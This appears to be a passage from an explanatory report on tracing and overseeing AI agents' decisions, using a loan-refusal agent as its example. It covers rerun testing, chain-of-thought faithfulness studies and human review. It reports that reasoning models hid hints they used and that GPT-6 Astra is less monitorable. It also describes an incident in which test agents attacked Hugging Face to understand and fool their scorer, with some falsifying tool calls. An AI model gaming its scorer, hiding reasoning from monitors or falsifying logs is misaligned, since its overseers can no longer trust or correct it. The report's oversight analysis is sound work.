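If the lender runs the agent again on the shipping worker's file, the agent may approve him, even if the lender's records are perfect.

The most common reason is that the software picks words partly at random. The model gives each possible next word a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

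$T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose "refuse" scores 2, "approve" scores 1 and no other word is plausible. The probability of "refuse" is 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the word with the highest score.

Even at a temperature of 0, the output can vary. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to changes in how busy the server is (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many requests arrive. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size changes how the computer groups the numbers it adds up. Computers round as they go, so the grouping can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant figures and adds 0.4 to 100 gets 100,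 and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

These tiny differences can change which word ranks first when two words have almost the same score, and all the later text builds on that word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, which sells a code-editing model, gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Outputs with different wording can still reach the same decision, so the lender should compare decisions rather than texts.

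Thinking Machines Lab published replacement code that gives the same result whatever the batch size, and LMSYS built it into SGLang, a program for running language models. Morph puts the extra computing time at about 34%. Only whoever runs the server can use this code, so the lender could use it with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that define it, but not with a model it reaches through a provider's service.

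A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on rules with nested exceptions in March and April 2026. With the same prompt and model name, GPT-5.4's accuracy on an insurance problem set rose from 96.6% to 100%, but that is only two more correct answers out of 58 and could be chance. The change in Claude Opus 4.6 is less likely to be chance. In March it failed seven scenarios about an invented spacecraft law, and when the researchers ran each one ten more times, it got all 70 answers wrong. In April it answered most of these scenarios correctly. The researchers sell a rule engine that competes with language models, so they have an interest in this finding, but they have published their test scripts and results.

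If the provider has retired the version that refused the applicant, the lender can't rerun it at all.

Even when a replay is possible, the lender learns much less from one run of the agent than from one run of the credit score, so it should run the file many times and count the refusals. If the agent refuses the shipping worker in 46 of 50 runs, refusal was the normal result for his file, and it makes sense to look for a reason there. If it refuses him in only 5, he was mostly unlucky. The same application would usually have succeeded, which is a strong reason to reconsider the refusal.

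### Testing whether the written reasoning is faithful

Researchers can test a chain of thought by adding something to the input that should not affect the answer, then checking whether it does and whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Those models are now old, and most current systems have had further training to write long reasoning before they answer.

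Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested two of these newer "reasoning models" in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A, or hidden-looking data listing A as correct. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

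In the same study, models that learned during training to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models from nine families, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also varied by type of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. Training method and model family predicted these rates better than model size did, so the lender can't infer how faithful its own model's reasoning is from results for another model.

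The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on how the text is classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A 50-point gap between two models is probably real, but a 5-point gap may only reflect the classification method.

In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the answer that a user sees. He searched both for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint pointed to:

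| Where the model's text mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models again differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers, but did so in its reasoning for 93% of them. If the lender saves only the agent's final answer, it may lose the only text that mentions what influenced the decision.

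This result doesn't prove that models recognise an influence and hide it. Young searched for words such as "pattern" and "source", which can appear for other reasons and are more likely to appear in the reasoning because it is much longer than the answer. Some models might also have picked the same wrong answer without a hint.

All these experiments used planted hints, which real files don't contain, but Young cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that also found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary prompts. Newer models may also be less easily influenced by hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less often than earlier models, which made these tests less informative. The post argues that the tests still mostly work. A model that ignores a professor's opinion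 could still be influenced by an employer's name, so the lender would have to test that separately.

Many researchers nevertheless treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using the technique regarded it as a way to make a model interpretable. The lender would make the same mistake if it copied the agent's reasoning into a refusal letter without testing it.

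### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

A model could use the hints in those experiments, such as a professor's preference for answer A, without writing anything down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested what happens when the model does need written steps.

In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), researchers gave three models mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues were simple, while others required calculation, such as working out the length of a sentence and adding 4,002. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple choice, so the models were unlikely to guess them. If a model got the right answer, it had almost certainly used the clue.

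METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's. When METR checked only whether the reasoning acknowledged the clue, it often didn't, even when the clue was complex, because the models could go through the steps without saying where the numbers came from.

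METR also had another language model read the reasoning and judge whether the first model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on simple clues, even when the reasoning never mentioned them.

These results fit fairly well with Anthropic's, although the two seem to conflict. If the agent has to add up the shipping worker's debts and compare the repayments with his income, it will probably write the steps down, and the lender can check them. The agent can react unfavourably to his employer's name without working through any steps, so its written reasoning may leave the reaction out. The lender can therefore rely on the written reasoning more for calculations than for impressions, which are most likely to involve unfair treatment.

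METR's detector also had an advantage the lender wouldn't have, because a right answer is suspicious when the model can't solve the problem itself. Many loan files contain several good reasons to refuse, so a refusal with a sensible-sounding reason wouldn't raise suspicion. METR also used what it called an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

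The models in METR's study date from 2025, and reasoning text may be becoming less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra's "monitorability" is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that its behaviour is harder to detect by reading its reasoning. Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes Astra's documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

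OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in code, and it considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. A lender doesn't tell its agent to conceal anything, so the agent's reasoning might be more informative than those tests suggest. But a newer model's reasoning may be less reliable than its predecessor's, so the lender should repeat its own tests whenever it changes models. Some providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which gives the lender less to check.

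### Asking the model afterwards

Asking the agent why it refused the loan is easy, and the answer often sounds convincing. A direct question can also reveal something the reasoning omitted. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned a hint in the prompt without being asked in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but when the researchers asked about it afterward, the models confirmed that they had seen it 99.4% of the time.

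However, a model can process a hint without being influenced by it. The employer's name is in the file, so the agent must have processed it, and confirming this wouldn't tell the lender whether the name affected the decision. A model may also agree with whatever a question suggests. If the lender asks "Did his employer affect your decision?", it should ask the same question about other details, including some that can't have mattered. If the agent says yes every time, its answers don't help the lender tell which details mattered.

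The lender can still use the agent's answer to choose which possible causes to test. If the agent now mentions irregular income, the lender can change the pattern of payments in the file and see whether the refusals stop.

### Rerun testing

In a rerun test, the lender changes one thing in the input, runs the original and changed versions many times, and compares how often each leads to a refusal. This extends the counterfactual test that traced the first applicant's refusal to the misread payslip. Testing her credit score took only one run of each version, but testing an agent takes many because its decisions vary between runs.

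Suppose a loan officer suspects that the shipping company's name affected the refusal. The lender takes these steps:

1. **Keep everything else the same.** The lender uses the stored documents, prompt, settings and model version. It also gives the agent the stored result of the company-register search, because a new search might return different information. It disconnects any tools that send letters or change accounts.

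2. **Change the name everywhere.** The employer appears on the payslips, in the bank statement and in the register entry. If the lender changes only the payslips, the agent may refuse the loan because the documents no longer match.

3. **Alternate the two versions.** The lender runs the original file, then the changed one, and so on. If it ran all the originals on Monday and all the changed files on Friday, an update on Wednesday could explain the difference.

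4. **Count the decisions.** The agent refuses the original file in 46 of 50 runs, and the version with a different employer's name in 12 of 50.

The refusal rate falls from 92% to 24%, a difference of 68 percentage points. With $n$ runs of each version, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_1-p_2)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The difference here is 0.68 ± 0.14, so the true difference is probably between 54 and 82 points, which is too large to reasonably attribute to chance.

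Fifty runs are too few to find small effects. If the agent had refused the changed file in 41 runs instead of 12, the difference would be 10 points and the interval would run from about −3 to 23, so the lender couldn't tell whether the name mattered. With the same rates and 200 runs of each version, the interval would be about 3 to 17.

### What a rerun test leaves open

The test shows that, for this file and this version of the agent, replacing the employer's name makes refusal much less likely. If the chain of thought mentions only repayments and income, it is incomplete, and a letter based on it would leave out an important cause.

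The lender can estimate the chance that the name caused this particular refusal, but can't be certain, because the agent sometimes refuses the changed file too. If both versions of the file were run with the same random choices, about 92 of every 100 sets of choices would lead to a refusal with the real name, and about 24 with the replacement. At most 24 of the 92 would have led to a refusal under either name, so the chance that this applicant's refusal depended on the name is at least 68 out of 92, or about 74%. That figure is an estimate from 50 runs of each version, and it holds only if the agent still behaves as it did on the day of the refusal.

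The lender also doesn't know what the agent associated with the name. The name might suggest a foreign country or an unstable industry, or resemble that of a company that went bankrupt. Or the replacement name might have been unusually reassuring. The lender can test more names, such as those of another shipping company, a local bakery and a company that sounds like it comes from the same country. If refusals fall only when the name no longer sounds foreign, the lender may be discriminating illegally. If they fall only when the employer is no longer in shipping, the lender has to decide whether its policy allows the agent to consider the industry.

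A lender that tests enough details will find false causes. If 20 of those details make no difference and it treats any result outside the 95% interval as an effect, it should expect about one false alarm. It should repeat any test that gives a surprising result with new runs before relying on it. The lender can also miss a real cause, as with a credit score, if either of two problems is enough for a refusal.

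Results also go out of date. In March, Simpson and colleagues could have been very confident that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail their seven scenarios, because it gave no correct answers in 70 runs, which put an upper limit of about 4% on its success rate. A lender that investigated a March refusal in April might have been testing a model that behaved differently under the same name.

The hint experiments use similar logic and show that adding one sentence can change a model's answer to an exam question. They don't measure how often a rerun test would find the true cause of a loan refusal. The rerun test's main strength is that it doesn't depend on anything the model writes about itself. It also works through an ordinary hosted service, as long as the provider still offers the same model version.

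The lender could use it to investigate the misread payslip. Suppose the payslip also lists 2,300 as the pay after deductions. If the model returns 2,300 in 30 of 50 runs, but in no runs with that line covered, it was probably reading the wrong line. The lender still wouldn't know why the model used that line, but it could rewrite the prompt to specify pay before deductions and check whether the errors stop.

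A test like this takes 100 runs for each suspected cause, and a long file may contain dozens of suspected causes. The test is practical for complaints and a sample of refusals, but probably not for every decision the agent makes.

### Measuring what happens inside the model

Rerun tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its internal calculations can sometimes trace how it got from an input to an output.

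In 2025, Anthropic published a method for this called *attribution graphs*. Its researchers trained a more readable substitute that imitates the original model's internal steps. The substitute is built from "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. For a single prompt, the graph shows which features the input activated, how they affected one another and how they contributed to the next word. Because the substitute is an approximation, the researchers checked parts of the graph by suppressing features in the original model and seeing whether its output changed as expected.

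In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph showed that one set of features estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but didn't match the graph, which is another reason to be careful with an agent's account of its own refusal.

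Anthropic said the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and that a person could need hours to analyse a prompt of only a few dozen words. The shipping worker's file might contain thousands of words, and each word the agent writes must be traced separately. Anthropic has since released tools that let others apply the method to some small open-weight models.

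A simpler method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts one thing from the model's internal activity, such as which answer it will give. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young describes 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, who used probes to show that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it. Young also cites a 2026 study by Ye and colleagues, who found that reasoning had less and less effect on the answer after about 70% to 85% of its length. If the lender's agent behaves this way, the last few paragraphs before a refusal may be the least informative part of its reasoning. A probe could show when the agent settled on refusing the loan, but not why it did.

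Both methods require the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a way to record its internal activity. A provider that offers a model as a service normally returns only text, so the lender can't apply either method itself. It could ask the provider to investigate, but few providers are likely to spend days on one customer's refused loan. The lender could get the access it needs by running an open-weight model on its own servers, but it would still need specialists, who might not find an answer.

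### An investigation that could not rerun the main model

The largest public attempt to reconstruct why agents acted had good records but no way to rerun the main model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. Most transcripts had small gaps, and over 7% contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, although all the cases METR found were small and obvious. Because the investigators couldn't read everything, they relied heavily on AI agents running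 GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These AI reviewers made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. They classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and found that 97 had shown interest in the software that scored their test. They judged this interest to be the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and concluded only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scoring software. Many of the agents' earlier messages were about how to fool the scorer, which supports that conclusion. METR had reason to be fairly confident about what the agents did and wrote, but less so about why. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and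 a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* confirms that the investigators could not query it. They therefore couldn't test whether those agents would still have joined the attack if they had seen different information.

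## Deciding whether to stop the system, add a person or carry on

An organisation that can't find out why its system acted still has to decide what to do with the next case. While somebody investigates the shipping worker's refusal, the lender's agent keeps receiving applications from people with short credit histories. The lender can stop the agent, let it carry on, or have a loan officer review its decisions until the lender can explain what the agent does.

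### The argument for a person as a temporary bridge

The argument for adding a loan officer has three premises:

1. Nobody can establish the agent's reasons for refusing an applicant.
2. A loan officer can judge the same application on its evidence.
3. The officer has reasons for that judgment and can state them.

If the officer's judgment then decides the case, the lender can explain the decision, even though it still can't explain the agent. The officer temporarily supplies reasons for individual refusals while the lender improves its records, tests the agent or replaces it.

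Under the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's supervisor for insurance and pensions, an insurer that can't fully explain the output of a system that processes text, images or video may compensate with other measures, such as human oversight, if it has no suitable alternative. The opinion covers only systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor treats as high-risk. These would include many systems that settle claims. EIOPA asks for training and clear responsibilities, but it doesn't address the important difference between requiring the person to decide the case and requiring them only to look at the output.

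### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The agent's reasons may be easier to find than the lender assumes. Rerunning the shipping worker's file 100 times showed that his employer's name made refusal much more likely. The lender could hide employers' names from the agent next week, which might prevent more wrong refusals than adding a reviewer would. It should also consider whether it needs this agent, because a scorecard with a few factors might be enough for many applicants with short credit histories, and the lender would see which factors led to each decision.

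A loan officer can judge an application only if she has the evidence and a standard she can apply. If the lender has deleted the payslips, she can't judge the application any better than the people investigating the agent's decision. Nobody can tell a repayment probability of 0.89 from one of 0.91 by reading a file, so the lender has to give her a written policy, such as a limit on the share of income that repayments may take. A human reader can't judge some cases at all. A payment company's model may stop a transfer because it resembles thousands of past frauds, while an analyst looking at that one transfer sees only a name and an amount. The analyst could phone the customer, but she would then be deciding on new evidence.

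People's stated reasons can also differ from their real ones. The officer might also distrust the shipping company and write "irregular income" without realising that distrust had influenced her. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, accepts that people explain themselves imperfectly, but points out that others can still judge their explanations. If the officer writes that repayments would take 45% of the applicant's income, a colleague can check the sum and look up whether she approved anyone else at 45%. So the third premise holds only in a weaker form, because the officer can give reasons that others can test, but they may not be her real ones.

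The conclusion follows if the officer makes her own decision from the file, ideally before she sees the agent's recommendation. It fails if she sees only a score of 0.87 and confirms it, because the score still produced the refusal and nobody knows any more about it. It also fails if she opens the file, finds nothing obviously wrong and accepts the agent's answer. The lender can test for this by giving officers the same file with opposite recommendations. If they refuse the shipping worker when the screen shows "refuse" and approve him when it shows "approve", the agent is still making the decision.

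An organisation can involve staff in automated decisions and still be wrong almost half the time. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse people of benefit fraud. A state review of 22,427 of these cases found that 93% of the accusations the computer had made alone were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Staff had played some part in roughly 28,000 others. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had re-examined 14,454 of those by May 2017 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the figures don't show how many errors the staff prevented.

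Even when an officer really does decide a case afresh, other outcomes can remain unexplained. If officers review only the applicants the agent would refuse, the agent still determines who is examined a second time. The officer can explain why she refused the shipping worker, but not why a similar applicant got a loan without anyone looking at his file.

### Whether accuracy matters more than explanation

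Some philosophers would question whether the lender needs a bridge at all. Buijsman sets out their case and then argues against it. London argues that doctors have a duty to prevent harm, and that where medicine doesn't understand the underlying causes, they should prefer the more accurate system to the more explainable one. Durán and Jongsma hold that people are justified in relying on a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs would fail their standard even if it scored well on tests, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality. Krishnan argues that an organisation can detect discrimination by checking how outcomes are distributed, without explaining any of them.

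If this view is right, handing decisions to people as a stopgap can do harm. For example, if the agent is more accurate than the loan officers, the officers would wrongly refuse more applications, even though they could explain each refusal clearly.

Buijsman's reply is partly about results too. An accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because in high-stakes work a person usually makes the final decision and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Mistakes are also harder to correct without reasons. For example, a loan applicant who accepts all the lender's facts but wants to dispute its reasoning can't do so without knowing what that reasoning was. Buijsman also discusses authors who value explanation regardless of results. Vredenburgh argues that people need it to speak up for their own interests, and Lazar argues that those who hold power over others owe them an account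 of how they use it. But Buijsman concedes that if an unexplainable system leads to better results even with these difficulties, the argument from results favours using it.

Buijsman argues that organisations should avoid reducing people to checking outputs. When the system's output is nearly the same as the decision, the person can only agree or object. As an alternative, Buijsman describes an experimental hospital system that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor then uses the test results to explain her diagnosis. Buijsman also describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which a radiologist and an AI system read the images independently, and the hospital called the patient back if either flagged something.

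The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas a hospital can often find out later whether a patient had the disease. The lender therefore has little proof that its agent's refusals are accurate, which makes them hard to defend on accuracy alone. Its approvals are easier to defend this way, and hardly anyone asks for the reasons behind them.

New Zealand's public accident insurer, ACC, uses software that can accept a claim but never decline one, according to its *Claims approval privacy impact assessment*, and staff make all the other decisions. The lender could copy this by letting the agent approve clear cases and sending the rest to loan officers without a recommendation.

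The lender would need far more officers than it may expect. ACC's *Request for business rules and framework for cover decisions* describes how the insurer first set its thresholds high, and the software accepted 70% of non-specialist claims. The remaining claims put considerable pressure on the assessment teams and affected their performance. The automated decisions had been accurate, so ACC lowered the thresholds after four weeks and again in February 2019, until the software accepted 90%. The lender also approves 70% of its applications, but it can't relieve its officers by approving another 2,000 people a month, because many of them might default.

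### Four jobs for a human reviewer

"Adding a person" can mean four quite different jobs, and only one of them reliably gives every refused applicant a reason.

| Job | What the person does | Does it supply reasons? | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding afresh | Judges the case from the file, without relying on the system's output | Yes, for every case | The harm is severe or hard to undo, the decision can wait hours or days, and there are few enough cases to read in full |
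| Approving before effect | Sees what the system proposes and the evidence for it, and can block it | Only if the person really weighs the evidence | The action is hard to undo, can wait a little, and turns on facts that a person can check quickly |
| Checking a sample afterwards | Decides a random selection of finished cases again | Only for the sampled cases | The harm is small and easy to undo, and decisions are too fast or numerous for a person to see each one |
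| Hearing appeals | Decides a case again when someone complains | Only for people who appeal | The organisation can undo the decision, and the people affected know about it and have the time and means to complain |

The shipping worker's application belongs in the first row because someone who is refused a loan can lose a house, a few days' delay is usually tolerable, and his file is short enough for a reviewer to read.

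An agent that pays invoices needs a mixture of autonomy and human review. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, a trade article based mostly on interviews with company executives, suggests letting such an agent settle small discrepancies within an agreed tolerance and send unusual cases to a person with the supporting records. A change to a supplier's bank details might need a separate check outside the agent's control, since money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover. The article also recommends limiting what an agent can do on its own when the business can't establish what information influenced an important outcome. The agent could still make recommendations or do work that can be reversed easily and at little cost.

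Canada's federal government uses similar criteria. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the duration and reversibility of a decision help to set a system's impact level, which determines the safeguards a department must apply. In an earlier version, the levels ranged from "reversible and brief" effects to "irreversible and perpetual" ones. The law firm Osler lists human involvement among the safeguards that may depend on the level. Adding an official to make the final decision doesn't exempt a department from these rules, because the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also applies them to systems that only assist the person who decides.

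An organisation may be able to reverse a decision without reversing its effects. The lender can offer the loan a month later, but by then the seller may have found another buyer. For fast decisions, it helps to compare the two possible mistakes. If a payment company holds a suspicious transfer for an hour while an analyst looks at it, a wrong hold usually delays the transfer by an hour, while a wrong release may lose the customer her money. The company can let the software place the hold and require a person to make it permanent. This doesn't work if the transfer is a deposit due in ten minutes, or if the software places holds faster than the analysts can review them.

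Appeals are the cheapest of the four arrangements and the easiest to overestimate. In Michigan, the state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud accusations were upheld, and that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). WKAR (2017) reported that the state later reviewed more than 62,000 cases that people had not appealed and reversed about 44,000. Because an appeals officer sees only the cases people appeal, the lender should use appeals in addition to one of the other arrangements. If most appeals succeed, it should assume that many people who didn't appeal were also wrongly refused.

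### When only stopping will do

A reviewer can't make every system safe to run. The lender should stop the agent, or the part of it that causes the problem, if:

- a wrong decision does serious and lasting harm before anyone could step in
- the file doesn't contain enough evidence for a person to decide the case
- the cases that need a person outnumber those the available people can properly read, and the rest can't wait
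- the agent can act without waiting for approval, or has already done so
- tests suggest unlawful discrimination that the lender can't yet isolate and remove.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making fraud decisions automatically in August 2015 and left them to trained staff, who could take longer over an accusation without leaving anyone worse off.

Stopping the system can also harm people who need the service. If the lender switched everything off, 10,000 applicants a month would wait, including about 7,000 whom it would have approved. It can usually stop only part of the system. It could let the agent approve applications but not refuse them, have clerks type in incomes while the language model is under investigation, or go back to an older scorecard. The lender should rehearse these steps before it needs them, because it may discover that nobody on duty has permission to switch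 the agent off.

It is reasonable for the lender to carry on without a person reviewing each case when the harm is small and the lender can undo it, or when anyone can check the output of the unexplained step. Nobody knows why the language model misreads some payslips, but a second program could compare each figure with the printed total and send mismatches to a clerk. The lender should still check a random sample, because otherwise it has no evidence that carrying on is safe.

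### What reviewing refusals costs the lender

Suppose that of the lender's 3,000 monthly refusals, 180 are wrong by its own policy. A review costs £8. Reviewers catch 40% of the wrong refusals, and each one they catch is worth £400 to the lender, mostly in profit on a loan that the customer repays. They also overturn 2% of the correct refusals by mistake, at an average loss of £150. If $n$ is the number of refusals reviewed, $E$ the number of errors among them and $c$ the catch rate, the monthly gain in pounds is

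$$400\,cE-8n-150\times0.02\,(n-E)$$

The lender could review every refusal or only the 1,000 closest to the cut-off, which contain 140 of the 180 errors.

| | All 3,000 refusals | 1,000 borderline refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the reviews | £24,000 | £8,000 |
| Wrong refusals caught | 72, worth £28,800 | 56, worth £22,400 |
| Correct refusals overturned | about 56, costing £8,460 | about 17, costing £2,580 |
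| Result | loss of about £3,700 | gain of about £11,800 |

The other 2,000 refusals account for the whole difference. They contain only 40 errors. Reviewing them costs £16,000 and catching every error would be worth £16,000, so review would at best break even, before counting the cost of any correct refusals that reviewers overturned.

The catch rate is the least certain of these figures, and the result depends heavily on it:

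| Share of wrong refusals caught | All 3,000 refusals | 1,000 borderline refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −£18,060 | +£620 |
| 40% | −£3,660 | +£11,820 |
| 60% | +£10,740 | +£23,020 |
| 80% | +£25,140 | +£34,220 |

Reviewing every case is worthwhile once reviewers catch about 45% of the errors, compared with about 19% if they review only the borderline cases. The table holds the 2% constant, which is generous because reviewers who overturn more refusals to catch more errors will probably make more mistakes too.

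The cost of a review and the catch rate are also connected. At £32 an hour, £8 buys 15 minutes, which may be enough to check a number against a payslip but not to decide a loan from scratch. If a fresh decision cost £20 and reviewers still caught 40% of the errors, reviewing the borderline cases would lose about £200 a month. If the extra time raised the catch rate to 60%, the gain would be about £11,000, almost the same as for the quick check. A fresh decision would also give the lender reasons to put in a letter, which the quick check may not.

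The lender also needs a source for the figure of 180 errors. If careful staff decided 300 randomly chosen refusals again and found 18 errors, the 95% range for the whole month would be about 115 to 280. With 280 errors, reviewing every refusal would gain about £12,600 instead of losing £3,700.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation accounts only for whether a refusal was wrong, but the lender considered adding a person because it couldn't explain its refusals. If it reviews the 1,000 borderline cases, the other 2,000 applicants still get decisions that nobody can explain. Forty of them were wrongly refused, but the remaining 1,960 may also want to know why they were refused, and may have a legal right to be told. Reviewing all 3,000 would leave the lender about £15,500 a month worse off, or a little under £8 for each additional refusal decided by a person. Where the law requires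 reasons, the lender can't withhold them because of the cost.

The lender may have a cheaper option, because these 2,000 applicants were not close to approval. A written rule, such as refusing anyone whose repayments would exceed half of their income, might also refuse many of them. If the lender used that rule instead of the agent to decide those cases, it could explain the refusals exactly and send its officers only the cases that no rule settled. A rule that the lender picked afterwards because it matched the agent's decisions would only be one more plausible explanation of them.

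The calculation also includes only the lender's money. Suppose a wrongly refused applicant typically loses £1,000, perhaps by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. If the lender counted that loss too, each error caught would be worth £1,400. Reviewing all 3,000 refusals would then gain about £68,300 a month, and reviewing even the 2,000 clear refusals would gain about £500. A regulator would include this harm, although the lender has no commercial reason to do so.

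Delay is also missing. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 reviews take 750 hours, about a month's work for five full-time people. If the lender has only two officers, the queue grows by about 1,800 files a month, and either applicants wait for weeks or the officers start to skim the files.

### A past decision that nobody can explain

Adding a reviewer doesn't help someone the system has already refused. If the provider has retired the model that refused the shipping worker, the lender can't rerun his file, but it can still do three things for him and others like him.

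The lender should decide his application again. A loan officer who hasn't seen the agent's reasoning should assess the documents he originally sent, under the policy in force at the time, because the lender needs to know whether it should have approved him then. If it no longer has the documents, it can ask him for copies. If the officer approves the loan, the lender should offer it to him, subject to any change in his finances, and consider what the delay cost him. Michigan had to return money as well as withdraw its fraud accusations. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) put the refunds at more than $20.8 million.

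If the officer refuses him again, the lender must tell him that the reasons are new. The letter could read: "We cannot establish why our system refused your application in March. A loan officer has now assessed it and also refused it, because the repayments would take 45% of your income and our limit is 40%." Without the first sentence, he would reasonably believe that the 45% explained the original refusal. That explanation would be plausible but unfaithful to the system's decision, and if the real cause was his employer's name, it would hide possible discrimination. The officer's reasons also may not satisfy a legal duty to explain the first decision, so the lender should keep any remaining evidence and get advice before treating the matter as closed.

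The lender should then look for similar cases without waiting for complaints. This is easy when it knows the cause. For the misread payslip, it can search for every application in which the recorded income equals the pay after deductions. When Michigan's agency re-examined its cases, it found a shared cause in 72% of the reversals. It had averaged people's quarterly wage information.

When nobody knows the cause, the lender has to guess which cases are similar. It could start with refused applicants who work in shipping, then take a random sample of everyone the same version of the agent refused. If officers decided 50 cases from that sample again and approved 10, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong refusals would be about 11% to 33%, assuming the officers are right. Even at 11%, the lender would have good reason to decide every refusal by that version again, starting with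 the people a loan could still help.

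## Making human review effective

Adding a loan officer to review decisions helps only if she notices when the system is wrong. Experiments show that people, including experienced professionals, often miss such errors. How often they catch them depends a good deal on how the organisation sets up the review.

### How well people catch a system's errors

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, mostly laws or bills, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies rely on people to correct the algorithms' mistakes but rarely cite evidence that people can, and Green concluded from earlier research that people can't do it reliably. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. US judges, by contrast, regularly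 depart from the advice of risk-assessment tools, but often to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing.

Green also cites research in which automation bias persisted after people had been trained and explicitly told to check the system's output. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that helps decide which families to investigate.

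Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, measured the problem across many tasks. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, all of which had tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different measures of performance, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

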